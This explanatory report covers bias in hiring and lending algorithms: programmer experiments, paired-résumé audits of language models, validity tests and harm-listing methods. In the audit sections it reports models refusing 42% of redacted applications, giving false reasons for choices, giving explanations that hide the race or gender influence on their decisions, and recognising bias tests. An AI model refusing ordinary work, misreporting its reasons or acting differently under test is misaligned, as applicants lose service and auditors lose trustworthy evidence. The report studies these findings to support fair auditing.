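The researchers ran a gender-swap test, in which each program assessed pairs of candidates who differed only in gender. If the two predictions differed, the program was using gender directly. This test cannot detect bias that enters through other inputs, such as occupation, because those stay the same within each pair. The researchers could look for errors of that kind too, because they had the real maths scores.

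Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers given representative data produced less biased programs, but a third of this benefit came from greater effort. They worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. Klein, reporting on a talk by Cowgill for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, notes that programmers therefore also affected the results, because data, effort and incentives interacted. This suggests that a bonus for accuracy may achieve little if the data are poor.

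The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. It was like a repair that makes a bathroom scale's readings steadier but still two kilograms too high.

Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced the bias in their programs, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. When they registered the study, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua suspected that programmers might ignore or misapply the guidance. The success of those who understood it is weaker evidence than the comparison between whole groups, because the researchers could not randomly assign who would understand, and those engineers may have been more skilled.

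The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low implicit-bias scores wrote less biased programs. The implicit-bias test measured associations between gender and careers. The finding about minorities is tentative because only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people across all four groups, were Black or Latino.

The experiment is good evidence that poor data can produce bias whoever writes the program. It is weaker evidence of how much of the bias in a typical company comes from its data, because the result depends partly on how unrepresentative the researchers made their sample. If the data had been less flawed, the programmers' choices might have accounted for a larger share of the bias. The four-page published summary gives the direction of most effects but not their size. The experiment also included few experienced engineers, although the researchers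 had planned to recruit 200 software developers in addition to the students.

### What builders report about themselves

*Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral thesis by Malone-Gawu (2025), puts more weight on the builders. It draws on interviews with AI practitioners in the United States (nine according to the text, ten in the table of participants), including data scientists, company founders and consultants. An AI architect said that developers trust their models because they built them, and that this makes faults harder to see. Another participant said that people cannot discuss bias in AI without discussing "bias in ourselves".

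Malone-Gawu treats these remarks as evidence that confirmation bias, automation bias and anchoring are a root cause of biased models. However, none of the twelve main interview questions were about cognitive bias, and Malone-Gawu had chosen cognitive science as a framework before the interviews. The participants mostly described misplaced trust and unexamined assumptions, and many of the psychological labels came from the analysis.

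Interviews can reveal what the experiment could not, such as when builders notice a problem and why they may not act on it. One participant explained that developers may see a bias and still have to deliver the product. But interviews cannot establish how often cognitive biases affect models or how much harm they do. People cannot report a bias they have not noticed, and confirmation bias makes contrary evidence easy to miss. Malone-Gawu did not test any of the participants' models and acknowledges that some participants may have given idealised accounts of their work.

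Direct observation can catch some of what people fail to report. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers think aloud for an hour each while they worked on their own projects with language models. The researchers recorded 2,013 actions and classified 48.8% of them as biased. Actions that involved a language model were more likely to be biased than the rest. "Fixation" led developers to undo or discard more work than any other category of bias.

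These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted each action, and they concern poor reasoning in ordinary programming rather than unfairness to any group. They support the participants' view that builders often reason badly, but not the claim that such lapses are a major cause of biased decisions about people.

Many of Malone-Gawu's participants wanted builders to reflect more on their own assumptions. The reminder in the Cowgill experiment, a mild version of this remedy, did little to reduce bias. Longer training might do more, but a company would be unwise to rely on awareness alone.

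### The case for diverse teams

Several participants also argued that a team from different backgrounds would have fewer blind spots. The Cowgill experiment does not support the simplest version of this argument, that women and members of minorities write fairer code. VentureBeat, a technology news site, misread the experiment's findings about demographics and had to correct its headline and article.

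Evidence from hiring also suggests that people do not automatically judge their own group more accurately. *Identifying and Overcoming Gender Barriers in Tech*, a field experiment with people assessing job applicants, found that employers wrongly expected female programmers to perform worse than male ones, and that female employers held this belief most strongly.

The case for combining the work of different people is stronger. Cowgill and colleagues found that prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men were more likely to make similar errors than a man and a woman, so averaging the two men's predictions removed less error.

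Averaging two models' predictions reduces error more when the models' errors are less correlated. If both models' errors have a standard deviation of *σ* and a correlation of *ρ*, the errors of their average have a standard deviation of *σ*√((1 + *ρ*)/2). If *σ* is 10 points on a maths test, averaging reduces it to 9.5 points when *ρ* is 0.8 and to 7.7 when *ρ* is 0.2. But if both models underestimate women's scores by an average of five points, their average will too. Diversity of this kind makes predictions more accurate, and it makes them fairer only if the builders' models do not share a bias.

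The experiment did not test whether diverse teams make better decisions earlier in a project, because the engineers worked on separate programs and the researchers had already chosen the label and supplied the data. In a company, someone who knows that many people in group B pay in cash could question the payment records before anyone trains a model. Malone-Gawu reports that participants from marginalised groups were more likely to challenge assumptions in the data. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few people's accounts of their own work.

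A lender that wants to know more about its customers should look for that knowledge directly, because a person's race or gender is only a rough guide to what they know about those customers. Branch staff or the customers themselves may know more. Some of Malone-Gawu's participants from under-represented groups also found it exhausting always being expected to raise concerns about fairness. Giving that task to a named person, with time to do it, would spread the burden more fairly.

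### Countermeasures that do not depend on self-awareness

A team can limit confirmation bias by writing down its choices before it sees any results. The hypothetical lender's plan would cover the definition of default, the inputs, the treatment of missing records, the formula for the cut-off and the tests. It could also commit the team to checking 100 recorded defaults from each group against receipts, whatever the default rates are. The team may change the plan later, but it has to record the change and the reason.

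The evidence for using a written plan is indirect. In one social science study, many research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Their answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones and correlated strongly with the teams' own views on immigration policy, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) recounts. This suggests that analysts with many free choices can drift towards the answer they expect. The study does not show that a written plan would have stopped them, or that the same thing happens when companies build loan or hiring models.

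AI agents that analyse data can have a similar problem. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing views on immigration and asked them the same question about welfare. The odds of measuring immigration by flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones, and this measure tended to produce positive conclusions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that agents with an anti-immigration view changed different choices than human researchers with such views did. A reviewer who knows only the usual human habits could therefore miss the agents' errors. The effect of assigned views may be temporary, since *Inference after coding agents* found that it no longer appeared in the newest coding agents.

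A team can run every reasonable combination of choices, a method called multiverse analysis. With three ways to treat missing records, two definitions of default and four cut-offs, the lender would have 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 results. If 22 of them showed a gap between the groups, the team could hardly present the other two as typical. *One Model Many Scores* proposes the method as a defence against "fairness hacking", which means selecting tests that make a model look fair. Its case study shows how much hidden choices can matter, but it does not show whether companies that use the method build fairer models.

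An independent reviewer did not build the model and gains nothing from its launch. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* offers some support for having reviewers examine the builders' choices. A statistical model given only a description of the choices made in an analysis could predict whether it would report a positive or negative effect, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That model learned from many analyses of one question, whereas a reviewer at a lender may have only one project to examine. The study of hospital software by Obermeyer and colleagues, described earlier, is a real example of what outsiders can find.

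A reviewer could also check whether engineers have applied technical guidance, which most engineers in the Cowgill experiment did not do. There is little direct evidence on how well such checks work inside companies. One of Malone-Gawu's participants described a team that had successfully built ethics checks into its development schedule, but that is a single account.

Averaging models from different builders has the most direct evidence, because Cowgill and colleagues measured the builders' errors against real test scores. The lender would ask two people to build models separately, then average the two scores for each applicant. It should choose a pair whose models make different errors on test data, since the builders' gender is only a rough guide to this. The main drawback is the extra time needed from a second builder.

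Averaging cannot correct a fault in the data that both builders use. If the lender has not fixed its payment records, both models will score group B's good payers too low, and the average of the two scores will also be too low.

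## Testing a bought-in language model whose training data are unseen

The checks described so far assume that a company can examine its training data and question the people who built its model. A company that screens job applicants with a general language model can usually do neither. A language model is software that has learned to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, and most providers keep that collection private. Even a model that anyone can download is a file of billions of numbers that doesn't include the text used to train it.

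A general language model also has no label to inspect, because nobody trained it to predict which recruits would do well at a particular firm. The invented lender's loan model, by contrast, learned from the lender's own borrowers. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use general models for hiring without adapting them, though business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to get. These employers can still send the model applications and study its answers.

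### Three places where bias can enter

Providers first train a language model to predict the next word in web pages, books and other documents. If those documents link certain names with certain jobs, the model can learn the link, which is a form of historical bias. Providers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, to make it helpful and inoffensive. This stage, called post-training, can weaken a bias, overcorrect it or add a new one. The firm controls only the last step, when it writes a prompt containing the instructions and background that accompany each application.

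Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten downloadable models before and after post-training. They asked each version to choose between two applicants for the same job, and varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones. The shift went against older applicants in eight of the ten models, and IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points. The effects on race and gender were less consistent. On average, post-training helped Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 points, but the race effect almost disappears when two unusual models are excluded.

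In Olmo 3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the age penalty grew while the model was learning from sample answers, so human ratings may not be the cause. The same stage brought the largest improvement in matching applicants' skills to the job, so a provider could not simply skip it.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed how much the prompt matters by testing models with and without a description of a real employer. For Mistral Small 24B, a downloadable model, adding Meta's name, location and company culture widened the gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The gaps in three commercial models stayed about as large when they removed the description's diversity language, which they had suspected was the cause.

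### How to run a paired-résumé audit

Economists have long sent employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A paired-résumé audit does the same to a model. Suppose the invented lender uses a language model to decide which applicants for branch jobs get an interview. It could test the model in these steps:

1. Choose the main comparison and the size of gap that would matter, and write both down before seeing any results.
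2. Collect realistic résumés for the jobs, including many borderline ones, and remove personal details. A model that accepts or rejects everyone cannot show a gap.
3. Make copies of each résumé that differ only in the name, and draw the names from a long list. A single pair of names might differ in the age or social class it suggests as well as in race.
4. Send each copy with the lender's real job advertisement, prompt and settings, and ask for the answer in the form that recruiters will use.
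5. Repeat each request, because a model can give different answers to the same text. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, sent each résumé 20 times, even though they had set the model's randomness to zero.
6. If the model compares applicants, show them in random order or in every order, and let it declare a tie.
7. Count the pairs in which only one copy gets an interview.

Suppose the lender sends 2,000 pairs, each with one copy under a name common in group A and one under a name common in group B. In 60 pairs only the group A copy gets an interview, and in 30 only the group B copy does. The gap in interview rates is (60 − 30) ÷ 2,000 = 1.5 percentage points.

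McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain such a gap. If the two counts are *b* and *c*, the test value is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*), which here is 29² ÷ 90, or about 9.3. If the model had no preference, a value above 3.84 would occur in only about 5% of audits, so the lender has good evidence of a difference. With 200 pairs and counts of 6 and 3, the gap would still be 1.5 points, but the test value would be only 0.44, so chance could easily explain it.

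The formula treats every pair as independent, but pairs that share a job advertisement are not quite independent. The lender can allow for this by drawing a new random sample of whole advertisements from its set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much the gap varies.

An audit that finds no disparity is informative only if it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested their method's ability to do this by adding disparities of known size to some of their data. The method recovered nearly all of a large disparity but could not distinguish the smallest ones from zero.

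### Fourteen models on the same test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the largest comparison of this kind. They took 6,006 entry-level US job postings and wrote four pairs of applications for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. For gender, they compared men's and women's names within each race, which gave 48,048 pairs per model. They tested 14 models on race and 13 on gender.

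The model was prompted to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview. In the table, a positive gap favours White or male names and a negative gap favours Black or female names. A dagger marks gaps that remain statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
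| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12† | +1.92† |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.68† |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.53† |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80† |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61† | −1.85† |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67† | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70† | −0.41† |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04† | −2.12† |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04† | −0.63† |
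| GLM-5.1 | −1.60† | −0.67† |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01† | −0.84† |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured White and male names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no clear race gap, and either favoured women's names or showed no clear gender gap. Among OpenAI's models, the race gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and was almost zero in 2026.

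The human baseline comes from a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Gao and colleagues put the gap in favour of White names at 1.6 points when comparing applications to the same employer, while Bone and colleagues cite 2.1 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was therefore somewhat more biased than human recruiters if the 1.6-point figure is used, or about equally biased if the 2.1-point figure is used.

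Gaps in percentage points also depend on how many people a screener accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applications, so those with White names got only about 2% more callbacks than those with Black names. But it rejected roughly 10% of applications with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so Black applicants were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

The reversal between GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models is clear, but one model is weak evidence about a whole generation. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the old bias and then became more precise. They also note that models with larger race gaps tend to have larger gender gaps in the same direction, as would be expected if the gaps had a common cause. But that pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the other 12 models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps is about −0.07,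 or practically none. The before-and-after comparison by Bone and colleagues also gives the post-training explanation only limited support, because two models produced most of the race shift.

### Why audits disagree

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found that language models favoured women in a Japanese setting. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format, added 12 pairs of Japanese names, and asked five models to score each candidate from 1 to 10. Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and 0.14 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although men hold most management jobs in Japan.

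The direction agrees with Gao and colleagues' results for recent models, but individual models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured women in the Japanese study and showed no gender gap in the American one. Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite. Whether the model gave a score or a yes-or-no decision may explain some of these differences, because an extra 0.16 points changes a yes-or-no decision only for candidates near the cut-off. The studies also differed in language, names, jobs and the amount of detail in the résumés, so they cannot show which difference mattered most.

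Some earlier audits found penalties for minority applicants. A 2025 experiment by An and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues summarise, found higher scores for women's names but lower scores for Black men's names. A firm that reports only an average for each race could miss this pattern. If a model raised Black women's callback rate by three points and lowered Black men's by three, the average race gap would be zero.

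Vohra and Ravikiran examined how much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant gap after correction. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale, but callback rates were about the same. The test used only 12 basic profiles in each field and could not rule out small ranking penalties in lending or triage.

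The audit found that the first candidate in a list gained an average of 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect on the rankings. But the direction of an order effect can vary. When Roy and colleagues asked four other models to compare two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

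Forcing a model to choose between résumés can create an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, compared résumés that differed only in a paragraph about activities and interests. When they forbade ties, some ethnic groups appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo-Australian candidates. The apparent disadvantage disappeared when they allowed ties, and most models rated at least 94% of comparisons as ties. Much of the gap had come from the order of the résumés and a preference for more complete ones.

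Models may also detect an obvious test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the models rated otherwise identical applications as tied every time, whether the applications differed in names signalling race or in hobbies. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a bias test 89% of the time. That figure fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. An employer should therefore avoid showing a model several copies of the same résumé side by side, and can instead send them in separate requests or mix them with applications of varying quality.

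Individual scores can differ widely even when an audit's average is reassuring. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames associated with protected castes. Yet GPT-OSS-120B scored one version of an engineer's résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers chose such examples after seeing the results, so the examples do not establish a pattern, but each applicant receives an individual score, not an average. In a parallel test of names common in the United States, one of the four models, Nemotron 3 Ultra, showed 29 significant differences between groups.

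### Does the model pick the better candidate?

Besides running a paired-résumé audit, the employer must test the model's validity, which here means whether it responds to relevant qualifications and ignores everything else. A program that chose interviewees by lottery would pass the audit, since a name cannot affect a random draw, but it would be useless for hiring.

Castleman and colleagues built such a test without any company's hiring records. They took job descriptions, listed the required and preferred qualifications in each, and generated a résumé with exactly the required ones. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, so that one candidate in each pair was better qualified by design. The table shows how often five of the nine models picked the better-qualified candidate. It gives ranges because two language models wrote the résumés.

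| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

When candidates were one qualification apart, Llama 3.3 70B chose the stronger one no more often than the 50% expected from a coin toss, although the audit by Gao and colleagues had found no clear race gap in the model. In most of its errors, it failed to choose either candidate rather than choosing the weaker one. Failing to choose would do less harm if a person then read both résumés, but the model would save the employer little work.

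The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates. The correct answer was a tie, but most models picked one of the two in more than 10% of cases. Some justified the choice with false reasons, such as better formatting. When the résumés mentioned race or gender explicitly, for instance through a professional award, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of pairs and other candidates in an average of 24%. Models that were good at finding the stronger candidate did not always treat groups equally. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at finding the stronger candidate but still selected groups at unequal rates when it had to choose, while GPT-5 was close to even.

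These figures are probably optimistic. When the researchers used anonymised résumés that real people had posted online, the models picked the better candidate an average of nine percentage points less often. Newer models may do better, and an employer can check by repeating the test with its own job descriptions.

Whether a model is asked for a score or a yes-or-no decision also affects validity. Roy and colleagues took résumés for 14 jobs and removed three required qualifications from each. Nemotron 3 Ultra's score out of 100 fell for all 14 jobs, but it became less likely to shortlist the candidate for only two of them. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. The cut-off score that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer that switches models and keeps the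 old cut-off could unintentionally change who gets an interview.

Neither study proves that its chosen candidates would do the job better. In a check by Roy and colleagues, experts agreed with the intended order of the résumés in about 80% of judgements, so they did not always consider the extra qualification decisive.

A model that screens résumés can respond to their presentation as well as to the candidates' qualifications. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao rewrote résumés in different styles without changing the qualifications. Across six small downloadable models, rewriting changed the result of between 29% and 46% of comparisons between two candidates. Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the six at identifying stronger candidates, still changed its result in 30% of comparisons. An applicant with a better template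 or writing tool could therefore be ranked above an equally good one, and a test that only swaps the names on résumés would not detect this.

### What changing names cannot reveal

Age is the clearest omission from name-based tests, because a first name gives only a vague idea of it. Bone and colleagues signalled age through graduation dates and found that all ten post-trained models called back older applicants less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Among older applicants, 20.1% were rejected by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of younger applicants. If many employers used similar models, an older applicant might gain little by applying elsewhere. The profiles were short and artificial, so the size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain.

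Disability bias also needs its own test. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave models candidates with the same qualifications and background but different answers to a question about disability. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. An employer that collects this information for diversity monitoring should keep it out of the prompt.

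Employment gaps are harder to assess from the available evidence. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with a gap perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards answering yes. But the question measured stated opinions. To find out whether a gap affects decisions, the lender would have to give the model two résumés that are identical except for a year missing from one work history.

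A person's writing can also reveal their background. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models judged the writers of tweets in African American English less favourably than writers of standard American English, both when judging them separately and when comparing them directly. This bias could plausibly affect hiring, but the evidence is indirect because people write applications more formally than tweets. A firm could test for it with cover letters that make the same points in different dialects.

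The software applicants use to write their cover letters can affect their scores, a difference unrelated to any traditional group. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 language models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score the letters. Letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop scored worst. When the screening model also received the CV, the differences shrank to a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale. Even so, in the least favourable combination, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that had written their letters.

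### What instructions and other remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests, the instructions reduced the gaps between groups almost to zero. When the prompt also included realistic details about the employer, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. These gaps were consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

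Asking the model to reason before answering did not reliably prevent bias. It removed the gaps that Meta's description had caused in three commercial models, but the gaps returned when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the race or gender signal changed, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. A recruiter who reads only the explanations would miss the bias, and people tend to follow a biased recommendation anyway.

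Hoffstedde and colleagues found much the same about instructions in the Japanese study. When they told the models to ignore names and gender completely, the advantage for women's names fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. They tested only one wording, so another might work better.

Removing the names nearly eliminated the gap, but this was to be expected because the name was the only difference between the two copies. Real résumés contain other clues. Chen and Xiao used anonymised résumés that all listed English as the only language, and the models still identified the intended ethnic background from the description of activities and interests in about 76% of cases. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Hiring scores did not differ detectably, which suggests that a model can recognise a person's background without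 acting on it. However, Karvonen and Marks found that several models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college, even when the résumé had no name.

Redaction can also cause refusals. GPT-4o refused to process 42% of the Japanese applications after the software had replaced the names with a privacy marker. If an employer treated a refusal as a rejection, it would turn away suitable people. The employer should count refusals during the audit and send those applications to a person.

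Karvonen and Marks had more success with a direct edit, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. A language model converts the text of a résumé into long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers compared the vectors for Black and White candidates, and for men and women, and found the direction *u* along which each pair of groups differed. They then replaced each vector *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*, where *u* has length 1 and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*. This gives every applicant the same value, *m*, in that direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

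The edit reduced the gaps in four downloadable models to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting the researchers tried. It also worked on the college signal, although they had derived the directions from different examples. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. A firm that can use a model only through its provider's service cannot make this edit itself. The researchers did not test the edit for age or disability.

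A firm without that access can still choose among models and prompts. It could run the paired-résumé audit and the validity test on several combinations of model and prompt, reject those that do badly on either test, and average scores over repeated requests. If the model compares candidates, the firm can present every pair in both orders and refer the pair to a recruiter if the answers conflict. It should repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model or the firm changes the prompt, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

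## Listing who may be helped or harmed, and how

Auditors find only the differences they think of testing for. A paired-résumé audit that changes only names will not reveal age bias, so someone first has to ask how the system might treat older applicants. Before testing, a team therefore needs to list the people its system could affect and how it could help or harm each of them.

The list should include more than the people the system makes decisions about. In August 2020, after cancelling school-leaving exams, the UK government used an algorithm to predict students' grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than expected, and poorer students were harmed most. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes how this also affected families, who scrambled to appeal, and universities, which had to cope with unexpected numbers of new students. The government withdrew the grades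 after protests.

### From the intended use to a ranked list

The work should start when the company scopes the project, while changes are still cheap. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, outline a guide from Microsoft with four stages: define the purpose, describe the uses, consider the people involved and assess the potential for harm. With misuse, benefits and ranking added, the invented lender could proceed as follows:

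1. Describe the intended use, including who acts on the result. Here, a model scores applications for personal loans and a loan officer makes the final decision.
2. Describe likely misuse. The marketing department might use the scores to pick targets for expensive credit, or busy officers might accept every score without reading the file.
3. List the people who use the system, then those who are merely subject to it, and then those it reaches indirectly, such as an applicant's family.
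4. Imagine each failure from each person's position. A wrongly refused applicant loses a loan, while a wrongly approved one gets a debt they cannot repay.
5. Write down the harms and benefits, naming who experiences each one and how it comes about.
6. Rank the effects by severity, likelihood and reversibility.

People who are only subject to a system are easy to forget because they are rarely part of the discussions about it. A language model can help list who may be affected. Tantalaki and colleagues showed GPT-4 such a list for a loan system, which included the bank's employees, other banks and applicants' families, and asked for a similar one for a hiring system. GPT-4 produced 13 entries, including current employees, labour unions and other companies in the industry.

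It is better to finish the list before discussing solutions. Buçinca and colleagues interviewed a policy specialist who said that product teams focus so much on solving problems that they often present a harm and its solution together. A team that works this way may overlook harms it doesn't know how to fix.

The team should repeat the exercise once it has a trained model, because it can then replace some guesses with observed errors. At the start, the lender can only suspect that people who pay in cash might be at a disadvantage. After training, the lender can see that group B receives lower scores and ask what happens to the people it refuses. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) found that standard assessment forms can prompt similar thinking, based on a classroom study whose test cases included a job-interview chatbot.

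### Kinds of harm to look for

The team can use a taxonomy of harms as a checklist. The review *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, the source of the earlier definitions of allocative and quality-of-service harms, describes three other groups of harms. Interpersonal harms include loss of control, loss of privacy and damage to well-being. For example, an applicant may feel helpless if nobody can explain a refusal. Representational harms affect how people see a social group, as when a system treats everyone from one district as unreliable. Social system harms are wider effects, such as growing inequality between districts.

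Some participants in Wang and colleagues' study called this taxonomy a "mental checklist" that gave them words for what they were looking for. But a checklist can also lead people to overlook harms it doesn't include. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) argue in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that researchers who recognise only allocative and representational harms miss many others that depend on context. Buçinca and colleagues instead built their categories from people's answers. One category covers legal and reputational harms, which matter to an employee who may be blamed for a system's mistake.

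### A matrix for the invented lender

An ethical matrix is a table with people in the rows, possible faults in the columns and effects in the cells. Researchers first developed it to assess biotechnology in food production. In the lender's matrix, the faults are three kinds of bias, and an extra column shows what happens if the model works as intended. The neighbourhood is the district where 1,600 applicants from group B and 400 from group A live.

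| | Model works as intended | Measurement bias: late cash payments recorded as defaults | Representation bias: few records of self-employed people | Deployment bias: officers treat the score as final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Quicker answers, and loans for good payers whom an officer would have misjudged | Good payers in group B lose loans or turn to more expensive lenders | Self-employed people get unreliable scores, and some good payers lose loans | Nobody considers an explanation, such as an illness that caused missed payments |
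| Loan officers | Less routine work and more time for difficult cases | They have to defend refusals that are wrong | They handle more complaints from self-employed customers | They lose practice and control but may still take the blame |
| Neighbourhood | More credit for households and small businesses | Less money reaches the district, and a model that uses postcodes also marks down group A residents | Fewer people can start or expand a business | Local knowledge no longer reaches the lender |

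The measurement bias column shows that a single bookkeeping error could hurt all three groups, so the payment records are worth checking early. Loan officers could gain or lose from the model, depending on how the lender uses it.

Tools built to find harms tend to leave out benefits. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to complete sentences such as "you may be harmed because", and Tantalaki and colleagues gave respondents only harms to choose from. A list of harms alone cannot show whether a project is worthwhile. The Microsoft guide is better in this respect because it also includes a question about how each group of people should benefit.

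The team should compare each benefit with what would happen without the model. If the lender's officers already misjudge group B more often than the model would, dropping the project would also harm group B. The team should also record who receives each benefit, because quicker answers for 10,000 applicants do not compensate a good payer who loses a loan due to a false record.

### What students expected from a biased hiring system

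A team can fill in the cells itself or ask other people to do it. Tantalaki and colleagues asked other people when they used ECHO, which was first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They wrote short scenarios about biased systems in hiring and medical diagnosis with help from ChatGPT-4. In one scenario, a company screens applicants for a sales job using software trained mostly on data about men who attended elite universities and worked in city branches. The software often rejects qualified applicants from other backgrounds.

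The 251 respondents were students at two European universities, mostly in science and technology subjects, who first attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each then read two scenarios, imagined being an applicant, a developer or the company, and chose up to two harms from a list. Those who imagined being an applicant also answered a question about harm to marginalised applicants as a group. ChatGPT-4 also answered every question, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

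The researchers report 15 scenarios with about 16 answers each, but they also give a total of 40. The published counts fit 15 scenarios in each field (five biases, each seen from three positions). The table shows the leading harms for hiring. Percentages in a cell can add up to more than 100 because people could choose two harms.

| | Representation bias | Measurement bias | Design bias | Evaluation bias | Deployment bias |
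|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Lost opportunity 58% | Lost opportunity 72% | Lost service or benefit 47%, lost opportunity 42% | Lost opportunity 72% | Lost opportunity 44%, lost service or benefit 39% |
| Marginalised applicants as a group | Stereotyping 47% | Demeaning treatment 50% | Demeaning treatment 47% | Reduction to a fixed category 56%, demeaning treatment 50% | Demeaning treatment, stereotyping and erasure 33% each |
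| Developer | Lost opportunity, alienation and reduced well-being 41% each | Lost opportunity 44% | Lost opportunity 44% | Extra work 47% | Loss of control 56% |
| Company | Lost opportunity 68% | Lost opportunity and lost service or benefit 57% each | Lost opportunity 94% | Lost opportunity 61% | Lost opportunity 53% |

Respondents expected applicants to lose opportunities under every kind of bias, which is unsurprising when a scenario states that the software rejects qualified people. The rows for developers and companies are more useful to a team because they suggest that a biased system may also hurt those who build or buy it. In the medical scenarios, the most common answer for patients was damage to health and well-being, so respondents adapted their answers to the setting.

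These percentages measure perceived harms, not how often a harm occurs or how serious it is. Most respondents had probably never developed a hiring system or run a company. With 18 answers in a cell, a single answer changes the result by almost six percentage points, and one of the 18 came from ChatGPT-4.

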